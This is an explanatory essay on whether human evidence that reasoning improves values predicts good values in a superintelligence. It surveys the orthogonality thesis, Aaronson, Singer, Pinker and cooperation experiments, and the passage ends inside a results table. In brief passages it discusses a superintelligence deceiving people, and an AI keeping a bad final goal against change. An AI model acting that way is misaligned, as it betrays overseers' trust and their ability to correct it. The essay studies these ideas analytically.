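# Human intelligence, education and historical moral progress as evidence that reasoning improves values

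## What is the argument from human reasoning to good artificial values?

The argument from human reasoning to good artificial values is a prediction, based on evidence about humans, of how a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, would behave. Its defenders hold that more intelligent and better-educated people, and societies where learning and open argument flourish, have tended to treat others better, and they expect the same tendency in machines. The argument rests on a common assumption. The philosopher John Danaher observed in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) that people like to think wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence, because that is how they picture intelligent humans. If this assumption is sound, it weakens one of the main worries about advanced AI, that a system could become extremely capable while wanting something terrible, or something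 pointless that leaves no room for people.

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Among people and among societies, more reasoning goes with better values.
2. The reasoning helps to cause the better values.
3. The same cause would operate in artificial minds.
4. So a superintelligence would probably have good values.

Psychologists and historians can test premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is about machines that mostly don't exist yet, so the evidence for it is necessarily less direct. The strength of the effect also matters. If reasoning improves people's values only slightly, and has an equally weak effect in machines, it would only slightly raise the odds that a superintelligence has good values. The conclusion could also be true even if every premise were false, since the builders of a superintelligence might succeed in giving it good values.

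### Possible minds and likely minds

The standing objection is that intelligence and values vary independently. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave this objection its usual form, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can use to pursue any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

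This is a thesis about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended a version that claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He pointed out that anyone who denies this must make the strong claim that, for some goal, no kind of training could ever produce a capable agent that pursues it, even if a whole society worked on the problem for a million years.

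Practical orthogonality is the stronger claim that, in the minds likely to exist, greater intelligence gives no useful reason to expect better goals. Someone can accept Bostrom's in-principle thesis and reject this one. Studies of people cannot refute Bostrom's thesis, because a single brilliant and cruel person shows that brilliance and cruelty can go together, and no correlation, however strong, could show that they cannot. Such studies can count for or against practical orthogonality, because it is a claim about what to expect, and averages are a guide to that. But these are averages for humans, and applying them to machines depends on premise 3.

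Armstrong began his paper with scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) through amoral (the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun) to evil (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons unit). He took this range as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect ethics. The list shows that high intelligence can accompany any of these kinds of ethics, but not how often it accompanies each, because he picked the names for their variety. He made a more modest claim about practice, noting that particular teams will build the first advanced systems by particular methods and will aim at a narrow range of goals. For them, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not supply good goals.

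### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis"

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year working on safety at OpenAI, argued against practical orthogonality. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he proposed that the angle between intelligence and good goals is large but less than a right angle, so the two are weakly related. He called this the Pretty Large Angle Thesis. He granted that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips could exist, just as there are people with an IQ of 180 and a deep knowledge of literature who care mostly about their next dose of heroin. But he denied that this would be the ordinary case, and thought that when intelligence and good goals diverge that far, something has usually caused it.

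Aaronson's main argument was that anyone who accepts practical orthogonality must stop believing that education makes people morally better. Education would then be good only for people who already share one's values, and everyone else would be better left ignorant. Aaronson believes education does improve people morally, so he rejects practical orthogonality. He credited education with wider circles of empathy, the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and the growth of individual rights, and he considered the Second World War an enormous test that practical orthogonality failed. He admitted exceptions, writing that the world would be better off if A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, had never learned how to build nuclear weapons.

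The weak point is the step from "education improves people" to "practical orthogonality is false". Joshua Zelinsky, in a comment under Aaronson's post, suggested that the typical human brain may be built so that learning moves a person closer to values most of us agree are good. That would be a fact about one kind of brain, so someone could believe it and send her children to university for that reason without expecting learning to improve the values of minds in general. Aaronson's "can't" is therefore too strong unless one already accepts premise 3.

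It is also unclear whether education changes people's goals or only their knowledge of how to achieve them. A voter who cares about children's health and learns that lead paint damages children's brains will vote differently and better, but her final goals will be the same. If all moral improvement through learning were like this, it would be no evidence against practical orthogonality, since a paperclip maximiser also gets better at serving its goal as it learns. Aaronson explicitly said that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. The reforms he listed do not settle whether he is right, because each could have come from better goals or from better knowledge of how to serve existing ones.

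Aaronson described the post as an emotional answer to an emotional question. When a commenter asked why analogies with humans should make him confident, he replied that he was far from confident, and that they merely lowered his probability that AI destroys the world. By 2025 he was more doubtful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice, and he called on governments to be more cautious. In the comments, he also gave a human counterpart of practical orthogonality that historians could check, namely the belief that having a PhD makes nobody less likely to become a Nazi. He doubted the strong forms of that belief too, but he did not think the answer was obvious.

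### The version from moral realism

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, opens with Aaronson's remark about education but makes a different argument. This argument depends on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks about them. It borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares normally about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. He has made no factual mistake, but his preference seems irrational, and the blogger infers that a fully rational person would drop it. The blogger argues that an enormously intelligent machine would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals.

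Bentham's Bulldog argued that general reasoning ability extends to morality, so a mind that can work out mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, should be able to work out moral truths as well. This was a reply to the objection that the machine might only become better at achieving the goals it already has. The blogger drew a parallel with humans, whom natural selection shaped to reproduce but who have reasoned their way out of some of the instincts it left them with. The blogger put the probability of moral realism at about 85% and ended up with a credence near 50% in the orthogonality thesis. The post still gave AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

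Bostrom had already addressed Parfit's character. He took no stand on whether the man is irrational, because such a man could still plan flawlessly, and planning is what makes an agent powerful. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a formidable planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. A moral realist can also object that reasoning is good at removing contradictions from a set of beliefs, but many incompatible moral outlooks may be free of contradiction, and then a thinker's conclusions depend on where she began. Bentham's Bulldog thinks reasoning also gives insight into truths the thinker did not start with. If people from very different starting points reliably reached the same moral conclusions after hard thought, that would be some evidence for insight, though shared human feelings could produce the same agreement. In the more guarded *Can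 AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog wrote that the largest obstacle is that nobody can generally verify answers to philosophical questions, which makes it less clear how an AI would come to know them.

A common reply to both writers is that the orthogonality thesis claims only that high intelligence and bad goals can occur together. This rules out a guarantee that intelligent systems will have good goals, but it is compatible with a correlation between the two in the systems people actually build, particularly if those systems learn from human writing. Aaronson accepted this when Yudkowsky, replying under the post, referred him to a fuller statement of the thesis. Aaronson wrote that he agrees with the thesis if it means only that such minds exist somewhere in the space of designs, and that his disagreement is about the minds people are likely to design. The reply is weaker against the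 argument from moral realism, which, if it worked, would mean that no fully rational mind could keep a worthless goal. But no average taken over human beings could establish a claim that strong.

### Judging, wanting and doing

"Good values" can mean at least three things. Moral judgement is knowing or saying what is right, moral motivation is wanting to do it, and moral conduct is doing it. A man may judge correctly that he should visit his sick father, not want to, and go anyway to avoid angering his sister. Another man may want to visit his father but never go.

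Aaronson noted that people who fear a paperclip maximiser suppose it would understand moral philosophy better than any human, which would help it deceive them. He found it hard to believe that such a mind would never apply that understanding to its own goal. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gave a reason why it might keep its goal even if it did. Changing a goal is usually bad from the standpoint of that goal. For example, a player who wants his team to win has a reason not to become someone who wants the other side to win. On this reasoning, a superintelligence with a bad final goal would usually keep it, whatever its capacity for moral judgement.

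The argument's conclusion is about motivation and conduct, but much of the human evidence that is easiest to collect is about judgement. A questionnaire records what people say is right, and an intelligent respondent may be better at guessing which answer looks good. Conduct is also hard to interpret, because a graduate with a career to lose has reasons to obey the law that have nothing to do with caring about anyone. When a reader pressed Aaronson with examples of brilliant scientists who did evil, he replied that in his experience kindliness has no correlation with education or intelligence. He thought that both do correlate with the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, premise 1 holds for that skill but not for kindliness, which is the disposition one would most want in a powerful machine.

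### What a correlation would and would not show

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two traits rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. Its square is the share of the variance (the spread between people) in one trait that the other accounts for. If intelligence and some measure of moral concern had a correlation of 0.2, intelligence would account for 0.04, or 4%, of the variance in moral concern, and other factors would account for the remaining 96%.

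Another way to get a feel for the figure is to pick two people at random and ask how often the more intelligent one also scores higher on moral concern. For traits that follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. With r = 0.2 the arcsine is about 0.201, which divided by π gives 0.064, so the answer is about 56%. A coin toss would give 50%. Aaronson put no number on his angle, but geometry supplies one, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to roughly 78 degrees, which is indeed pretty large.

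A link of this size is little help in predicting any one person's moral concern, but of people two standard deviations above average in intelligence (about one in 44), some 66% would be above average in moral concern. Measurements within the human range cannot show whether the same trend continues far beyond it.

The number also doesn't establish what causes the difference. Wealthy parents might give a child both better schooling and a more secure, generous outlook. There may also be a selection effect, meaning that the groups differed before the supposed cause. If half of school-leavers are tolerant, and 60% of the tolerant ones go to university compared with 40% of the others, then 60% of graduates will be tolerant compared with 40% of non-graduates, even if university changes nobody's mind. Comparisons between whole societies have this problem more severely, because literacy, wealth, city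 life and representative government have tended to arrive together and there are few independent cases. A researcher who wants to support premise 2 needs better evidence, such as a comparison of the same people before and after their studies, or the effects of a change in the law that kept some children in school longer than others.

### Better by whose standard?

This argument presupposes some way of telling better values from worse. If "better" means "closer to what educated people now believe", premise 1 is too easy to satisfy, because educated people will score well whether or not learning has improved anyone's values. Aaronson's list of improvements is open to this suspicion, since he described them as what we associate with liberality and the Enlightenment, and those are the values of the class that writes most such descriptions. This doesn't show that the list is wrong. Almost everyone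 now agrees that ending slavery was an improvement, and there are arguments for that verdict that don't appeal to who holds it.

*Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry* contains a thought experiment in which a superintelligence appears in the 1800s and permits slavery without question. Anyone who would call this a failure is judging by something other than the accepted opinion of the time, and must allow that accepted opinion today could be just as seriously wrong. The same problem arises with language models, because they learn from what people have written. In *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson discussed experiments in which such models seemed to contain a general direction from good to evil. He warned against treating this as evidence for moral realism, since the models were presumably learning what their training text generally presents as good.

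A safer standard is one that people with very different moral views could accept before they see the results. Two examples are refusing to inflict great suffering for a trivial gain and keeping a promise even when breaking it would be advantageous. A natural third candidate is the breadth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts as mattering for their own sake. Defenders of the argument rely on this standard most, but people who agree that cruelty is wrong still disagree about whether embryos or insects belong in the circle, so widening the circle is not necessarily an improvement.

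## How could reasoning widen moral concern?

Premise 2 of the argument, that reasoning helps to cause better values, needs a mechanism. The philosopher Peter Singer proposed the best-known one, the "escalator of reason", in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compared starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. His example was Thomas Hobbes, who opened a copy of Euclid and swore that one of the theorems was impossible, then followed its proof back through earlier theorems until he had to accept it. Singer thought ethics can develop in the same way, with reasoning leading people to moral conclusions they did not set out to reach, above all to wider moral concern.

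### From the group to outsiders

In Singer's account, concern for others first came from evolution, not reasoning. Many social animals help their relatives, and some return favours and turn on those who don't. Early humans had these tendencies before they could argue about them. Language then let people ask each other, "Why did you do that?" A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining itself, but a person who judges two similar acts differently can expect to be asked what the difference is.

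In Singer's example, someone takes nuts that others gathered but lets nobody take hers. She has to give the group a reason, and "because it benefits me" will persuade nobody else. Suppose she says that great warriors deserve more nuts. The others may suspect that she likes this rule only because she is a great warrior. But even if she is insincere, the rule commits her to consequences she may not like. Any equally good warrior may have as many nuts as she does, and she will deserve fewer when her fighting skills decline.

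Singer then argued, by ruling out alternatives, that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. One alternative is a rule that all members of a group should pursue their own interests. If they adopt it because everyone does better that way, as Adam Smith argued about markets, their basic value is already the good of all. If they adopt it whatever its effects, it may ruin them all, and it is hard to see why they would agree to it. Singer argued that a rule such as "never lie" is either useful to everyone or expresses some people's preferences, which should count for no more than other preferences of the same strength. He also considered whether such a rule could be true regardless of what anyone wants, but dismissed this idea as too mysterious to rely on.

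So far the principle covers only the group. The Bible forbids the Israelites to use one another as slaves, but lets them buy slaves from the surrounding nations and keep them permanently. An Israelite could defend that code to other Israelites, but hardly to a Canaanite. Singer argued that someone who has reasoned this far cannot comfortably stop there. They already reject "it benefits me" and "it benefits my village" as justifications, and "it benefits my society" is the same kind of reason applied to a larger group. Unless they can find a difference between insiders and outsiders besides the fact that the insiders are their own, they have to count the outsiders' interests as well.

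The same question applies to animals, and Singer would exclude from moral concern only things that cannot feel, such as trees, because nothing we do matters to them. In a later column for Project Syndicate, he described the moral circle as having widened from the tribe to the nation, then to the race, all human beings and finally animals.

### A defence of slavery

A slaveholder who says he may own another man because he is the more intelligent of the two is relying on the principle that the more intelligent may enslave the less intelligent. Under that principle, he must become the slave of the first person he meets who is more intelligent than he is. Abraham Lincoln made this argument in a private note that historians usually date to 1854. He also argued that if fairer skin gave someone the right to enslave others, anyone with fairer skin than the slaveholder could enslave him.

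The slaveholder might instead say that anyone below a certain level of intelligence may be enslaved, and set the level below his own. Then he has to explain why a nephew who falls below that level is free while a slave who is well above it is not. He may insist that no slave is that intelligent, but that is a factual claim that people can check. Knowledge therefore matters as well as logic. Singer quoted the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American racism in the 1940s. Myrdal thought that false beliefs make prejudice easier to justify, and that science and education make such beliefs harder to maintain.

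The argument defeats the slaveholder's justification. It doesn't free anyone, since he could stop offering justifications and keep his slaves.

### Pinker's additions

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a book about why violence has declined, the psychologist Steven Pinker adopted Singer's idea of the escalator and made two additions to it. The first is that abstract thinking helps people detach themselves from their own point of view. Singer wrote as if anyone who can follow an ordinary proof can also take the impartial view, which gives little reason to expect cleverer people to be morally better. Pinker treated the ability to take that view as a matter of degree. Someone with practice in hypothetical thinking can take "suppose you had been born a slave" seriously, while someone without it may reply that he wasn't. Pinker therefore thought that the Flynn effect, the rise in average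 intelligence-test scores across generations during the twentieth century, could have moral consequences.

He also adds that reasoning shows people what they would gain from mutual restraint. Suppose two villages are deciding whether to raid each other. If neither raids, each gains 5. If only one raids, it gains 10 and its victim loses 20. If both raid, each loses 10. Each village does better by raiding, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither raids than if both do. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Understanding it doesn't end the raids, because each village can still gain by breaking the peace, but it gives the villagers a reason to want a ruler who punishes raiders. Trade also gives people a reason for restraint. *Swords into Syllogisms*, a critical review of Pinker's book in The New Atlantis, summarised the point by noting that a man who buys my beef is worth more to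 me alive than dead.

Detachment from one's own viewpoint could in principle extend concern to anyone. Mutual restraint works through self-interest, so it protects only those who can retaliate or who have something to offer. It does nothing for farm animals, and a planter who profits from slavery and has little to fear from the people he enslaves would not benefit from it.

Pinker expected free, rational people who discuss their views and correct them by logic and experience to converge on certain conclusions. He compared them with molecular biologists, who were bound to find that DNA has four bases, because it does. The New Atlantis called his confidence in reason "curiously gullible". The comparison with biology is fairly good for practical questions, such as whether cruel punishments deter crime, because experience can correct a wrong answer. It is weaker for whose suffering counts, since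 no experiment could show that an answer to that question was wrong.

### Can consistency narrow concern?

A person who notices an inconsistency in her views has to change something, but logic doesn't determine what. For example, someone who loves dogs and eats pork can give up pork or decide that dogs matter less than she thought. Fanselow raised this problem in a dissertation on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and judgements about cases until they agree.

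People sometimes resolve an inconsistency in the less generous direction. In a well-known pair of moral dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of pulling a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it, though this would also kill one person and save five. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, describe experiments in which people who had already condemned the push became more likely to condemn the switch too. The usual explanation is that the order in which people hear the stories irrationally affects their judgments, but Kumar and May think these people were probably treating like cases alike. If so, they became consistent by rejecting a rescue they would otherwise have approved.

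Singer accepted that people can also remove an inconsistency by adopting an implausible belief that reconciles the two views, or by losing interest in the subject. But, again drawing on Myrdal, he expected the wider view to win more often in the long run. People who argue with someone from another group look for premises that the other person already holds, and claims about all human beings are more widely shared than claims about one region or class. A white farmer cannot expect a black lawyer to accept a rule because it favours white farmers. This is a good reason to expect moral concern to widen where different groups argue with each other, but a much weaker reason to expect it to widen in a group that talks only to itself.

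One of Singer's historical examples is an old French law under which the state confiscated a foreigner's property when he died. In 1790 the Revolutionary National Assembly abolished the law as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Napoleonic Code partly reversed this, limiting the change to foreigners whose own countries treated the French equally well. The restriction lasted until 1819. Singer attributed the eventual outcome to reasoning, but self-interest could also explain it, because countries that trade with each other benefit when foreigners can own property securely.

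The step to outsiders has a further gap, because a rule can favour one's own society and still be impartial. "Everyone should put their own society first" applies equally to everyone, so a Canaanite could accept it, whereas "my society comes first because it is mine" sounds arbitrary. Singer himself noted that ethical systems everywhere recognise special duties to family on these terms, so that my duties to my children are no more important than yours to your children. Singer's *Outsiders* (2004) offers a partial answer. Thinkers of other times and places found it obvious that they owed more to people of their own race or religion, and few ethicists now agree, so the obviousness of favouring fellow citizens isn't enough to justify it either. This removes one justification for the patriot's rule, but it doesn't show that the patriot contradicts himself.

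Singer later decided that his original argument had claimed too much. In an afterword to the 2011 edition of *The Expanding Circle*, he pointed out that the factual claim "my interests are one set among many" doesn't prove the moral claim "my interests are no more important than anyone else's". A person can also be impartial without giving all interests equal weight, for example by holding that nobody should ever push a stranger to his death, even when the push would save her own life. In response to these problems, Singer became more open to the idea of objective moral truths, which he had once thought too mysterious. This makes his position more like the argument from moral realism. If there are no such truths, consistency settles much less in ethics than the comparison with Euclid suggests.

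### The consistent egoist

Someone could accept every step and still act selfishly. "From an impartial point of view, my interests are no more important than yours" does not contradict "I shall pursue only mine". Such an egoist would argue impartially in public, because nobody would listen to anything else, but privately aim only to help himself. Singer admitted that this is hypocritical but perfectly consistent, and that some swindlers reason brilliantly. Britain's blood service relied on unpaid donors who never learned who received their blood. The 94% of people who did not donate no doubt included many who could reason as well as the donors.

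Singer replied that people find such a life hard to keep up. Inconsistency makes them uncomfortable, a feeling that the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance and compared to hunger. Deceiving even one's friends is a strain for people with emotional ties to a community, and those who live only for their own pleasure tend to find it unsatisfying. Singer also thought that the habit of reasoning can create new wants. People built cars to get places and then discovered that they liked driving. Similarly, someone who begins to reason impartially to satisfy others may come to prefer acting on the conclusions.

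All of this seems plausible about people, and it explains why consistent egoists are rare. But it relies on sympathy and a dislike of living falsely, so an agent with neither would have no reason to change. Even in people, Singer thought, the desire for consistency is often weaker than the desire to help oneself and one's family, which evolved earlier. He concluded that reasoning affects the moral code a society can publicly defend more than it affects what any individual does. This implies that reasoning improves moral judgement more reliably than moral motivation or conduct.

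Singer also gave an evolutionary argument that wider concern comes with the ability to reason. Evolution should have eliminated a mere feeling of benevolence towards strangers who never repay it. He proposed that concern for strangers survived because seeing that their interests matter takes essentially the same ability as reasoning, which was too useful to lose. At most, this shows that evolution would preserve the judgement that strangers' interests matter. A creature that made this judgement but didn't act on it would keep all the advantages of reasoning without making sacrifices to help strangers.

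Singer acknowledged in his afterword that believing in objective moral truth does not solve the problem. Following Parfit, he held that people can have a reason without being moved by it. A man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays still has a reason to avoid agony on those days. Likewise, a rich person may have a decisive reason to give to Oxfam but no wish to do so.

### Haidt, Greene, and arguments between people

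The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning produces many moral judgements. In one of his studies, people read about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly condemned it. They mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, and when the researchers reminded them that the story ruled out both, many stuck to their judgement and said they couldn't explain it. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that people usually judge by quick intuition, and that their reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to defend the judgement.

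Kumar and May think the study shows less than this. The participants may have considered incest wrong because it is risky, even when it turns out well, and later experiments found that people take risk into account in such cases. Or they may have reasoned that incest is wrong and that this was incest, and struggled only when the researchers asked why incest is wrong, a question philosophers also find hard. Other evidence for the power of gut feeling has turned out to be weak. Early experiments suggested that a foul smell or a bitter drink makes people's moral judgements harsher, but a meta-analysis that included unpublished studies found at most a tiny effect.

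Joshua Greene's dual-process view, which distinguishes fast, emotional responses from slow, deliberate thinking, gives reasoning a larger role. In his brain-imaging studies, people showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when considering cases like the footbridge than when considering cases like the switch. The minority who approved of the push showed more activity in areas associated with deliberate thought. Singer took this as evidence that reasoning can overcome an inherited reaction.

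Other researchers have challenged that reading. Kumar and May argue that people who condemn the push are also reasoning, because they unconsciously apply rules, such as one against using a person as a means. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences, the opposite of what one would expect from the dual-process view. The trolley cases are also an imperfect test of Singer's claim, because all six people in danger are already inside the moral circle, and participants disagree only about when it is permissible to sacrifice one of them.

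The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar (the Kumar of Kumar and May) offered an account closer to Singer's, which they call consistency reasoning. One person points out that another has judged two similar cases differently, and the other must find a morally relevant difference or change one of the judgements. Neither has to state a general principle. A parent does this by asking a child, "How would you like it if he did that to you?" A friend may ask a dog lover how pigs on factory farms differ from dogs and, when she answers that dogs are intelligent, tell her how intelligent pigs are. Her feelings are part of the reasoning, because the argument begins from her horror at cruelty to dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents this as a more optimistic response to the conflict between fast and slow thinking, since comparing cases is one way to resolve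 it.

Kumar and May illustrate the process with Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas congregation notorious for picketing military funerals and denouncing gay people. She left in 2012, after people she had befriended on Twitter persuaded her that her beliefs were inconsistent. By her own account, she listened because they were friendly, but she might never have changed her mind without the arguments.

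They explain the growing acceptance of gay people partly in the same way. Many straight people learned that a friend or relative they admired was gay, and reasoned that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. Some made an exception only for the person they knew, which avoided the inconsistency without widening their concern. Affection for one gay person may also spread to others without any reasoning, and the two processes would look much alike from the outside.

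A controlled experiment gives better evidence that an argument can change conduct. Researchers randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study either an argument against eating factory-farmed meat or an argument for giving to charity. Over the following weeks, those who had studied the meat argument bought slightly more meatless meals at the campus dining hall.

### Reasoning alone, and reasoning without concern

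The accounts differ in their implications for someone who cares about a few people but reasons entirely alone. They also have implications for someone who has many people to argue with but initially cares about none of them. Most of the entries below are inferences from theories developed with ordinary people in mind.

| Account | Cares about a few people, reasons alone | Argues with others, cares about none of them |
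|---|---|---|
| Escalator of reason | May question the limits of its concern, though nobody demands a justification | Learns to argue impartially, with no motive to act on it |
| Mutual restraint | No change, as there is nobody to bargain with | Keeps agreements for as long as that pays |
| Haidt's intuitions first | Gets better at defending what it already believes | Gets better at justifying what it wants |
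| Greene's dual process | Can overrule a first reaction by weighing costs and benefits | Weighs only the costs and benefits to itself |
| Campbell and Kumar's consistency reasoning | Overlooks many of its own inconsistencies | Has no moral reactions to extend to new cases |

On most of these accounts, reasoning by oneself looks like a poor way to improve one's values. Haidt's theory allows that other people can change someone's mind by prompting new intuitions, which a person seldom does for herself. A person reasoning by herself also lacks an opponent, and Kumar and May argue that an opponent can help correct for biased reasoning. When a liberal and a conservative each defend what they already think, but stay open to good arguments and alert to bad ones, the better argument may win even though neither was looking for the truth.

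None of the accounts explains why a reasoner who cares about nobody else would start to. Pinker's book set two conditions for reason to lead towards non-violence: the reasoners must care about their own well-being, and they must live among others who can affect it and can follow their arguments. An agent that met both conditions would have grounds for restraint towards its equals, but would lose them once it became powerful enough to ignore those equals. Pinker is a leading defender of the escalator in human history, but he does not rely on it for machines, because he does not expect intelligence to supply good or bad motives. In a 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he said that motivation is logically independent of calculation and that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals its makers program into it.

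It is unclear how much concern a reasoner needs at the start. Someone who cares about a single friend can already ask why that friend's pain matters more than a stranger's, though many people find "She is my friend" a perfectly good answer. Whether artificial minds would have any concern to start with is a separate question.

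## Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

Laboratory games are one of the better ways to study how intelligence affects moral conduct, because players gain or lose real money by what they do. When the same two people play each other repeatedly, more intelligent players tend to cooperate more. Their cooperation could be strategic, meaning that a purely selfish person would also choose it for its long-run benefits, or altruistic, meaning that they give up something they don't expect to get back. The argument from human reasoning requires the altruistic kind, since a superintelligence with bad goals would also cooperate whenever cooperation served those goals.

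### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma that Pinker's villages faced, holding back from a raid counts as cooperating and raiding as defecting. Several of the experiments below used a version in which a player earns the following number of units per round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

Defecting earns you 50 instead of 48 if your partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if he defects. So a selfish person has no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game, where anonymous strangers play once. Yet in David Sally's 1995 review of such experiments, roughly half the players of one-shot games cooperated.

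Repeating the game lets each player reward or punish the other. The players mustn't know which round will be the last. If they did, they would have no selfish reason to cooperate in that round, so they would have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Experimenters therefore have a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. The chance that it does, called the continuation probability, works like patience because both determine how much weight a player should give to later rounds.

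The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four people have 40 cents each and can put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with 80 cents. If one player keeps his 40 cents while the others give all of theirs, he ends up with 100 and they end up with 60. A player gets back only half a cent for each cent he contributes, so a selfish one contributes nothing.

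### Groups sorted by intelligence

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports the most thorough experiment on intelligence and repeated games. The researchers first gave students at the University of Warwick 30 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a pattern. On another day, they put the students who had scored above the median in one session and the rest in another. They didn't tell the students how they had chosen the groups, and when they later asked roughly 100 students to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

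In the main treatment, 66 students played in the higher-scoring sessions and 64 in the lower-scoring ones. The two groups were similar in personality and cultural background. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above against an anonymous partner from the same session. After each round, the game had a 0.75 probability of continuing. When a game ended, the student started another with a new partner, continuing this way for 30 or 45 minutes. Each payoff unit was worth 0.4 pence.

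In the 2017 working-paper version of the article, Proto and colleagues reported that the two groups cooperated at similar rates, with no significant difference, over roughly the first 20 rounds. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring one.

Much of the gap came from small lapses. Players in the lower-scoring group were more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both partners had cooperated. This gained them 2 units, or less than a penny, and put the rest of the game at risk. The researchers compared these lapses to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. The lapses were rare, but their effects built up as partners responded to them. When a partner defected, both groups nearly always defected in return, so the higher-scoring players were no more forgiving. If anything,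 they retaliated slightly more often.

The researchers also ran sessions that mixed stronger and weaker reasoners. Cooperation rose in both groups, and their earnings converged. Over the first 12 games, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, but not significantly different in the higher-scoring sessions. The weaker reasoners therefore gained from playing with stronger ones, even though the stronger ones might have been expected to take advantage of them.

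In two other games, intelligence made little difference. In a stag hunt, two players earn 48 each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Both groups soon settled on the stag. In a battle of the sexes, the players must agree on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives the first player 48 and the second 25, and the other reverses these amounts. If they fail to agree, neither earns anything. They can share the gains fairly by taking turns. The higher-scoring group started taking turns somewhat sooner, but once pairs had started, both groups kept to the arrangement about equally well.

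Players have no reason to break an agreement in either of these games, because whoever breaks it immediately earns less. The researchers then tested a version of the battle of the sexes with a compromise worth 48 to each player, which either could abandon for an immediate 52. The higher-scoring group again did better. Intelligence mattered when players had to give up a small gain now to protect a larger one later.

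### What cooperation was worth

With a continuation probability of δ, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 4 rounds when δ = 0.75. Two players who always cooperate can each expect to earn

48 × 4 = 192 units.

Suppose instead that one of them defects at the start and the other responds by defecting for the rest of the game. The first player earns 50 once, and then 25 in each later round, of which he can expect three:

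50 + 25 × 3 = 125 units.

He gives up 67 units on average for an immediate gain of 2. Defection also loses units on average when the punishment is milder. A player using "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Someone who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperating gains 2 units, but there is a 75% chance of another round, in which he earns 12 instead of 48, so his expected loss in that round is 27 units.

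More generally, cooperating with a partner who would punish defection for the rest of the game pays as long as

48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.08. A selfish player should cooperate with such a partner even if there is only a one in ten chance of another round.

The partner may, however, be someone who always defects. Opening with cooperation against such a partner loses 13 units, earning 12 instead of 25. When δ = 0.75, cooperating still earns more on average if at least 16% of partners will cooperate in return. When δ = 0.5, a game lasts only two rounds on average, so lasting cooperation earns 96 units and defection followed by punishment earns 75. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if at least 38% of partners will cooperate in return.

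Proto and colleagues tested that shorter game too, with different students. They estimated which strategies players used in their last five games, and what each strategy would have earned against the others in the same group. "Conditional cooperation" in the table below covers tit for tat and similar strategies.

| Group | Chance of another round | Players who always defected | Units per round from always defecting | Units per round from conditional cooperation |
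|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 0.75 | 4% | 32.7 | 46.9 |
| Lower-scoring | 0.75 | 44% | 29.0 | 36.4 |
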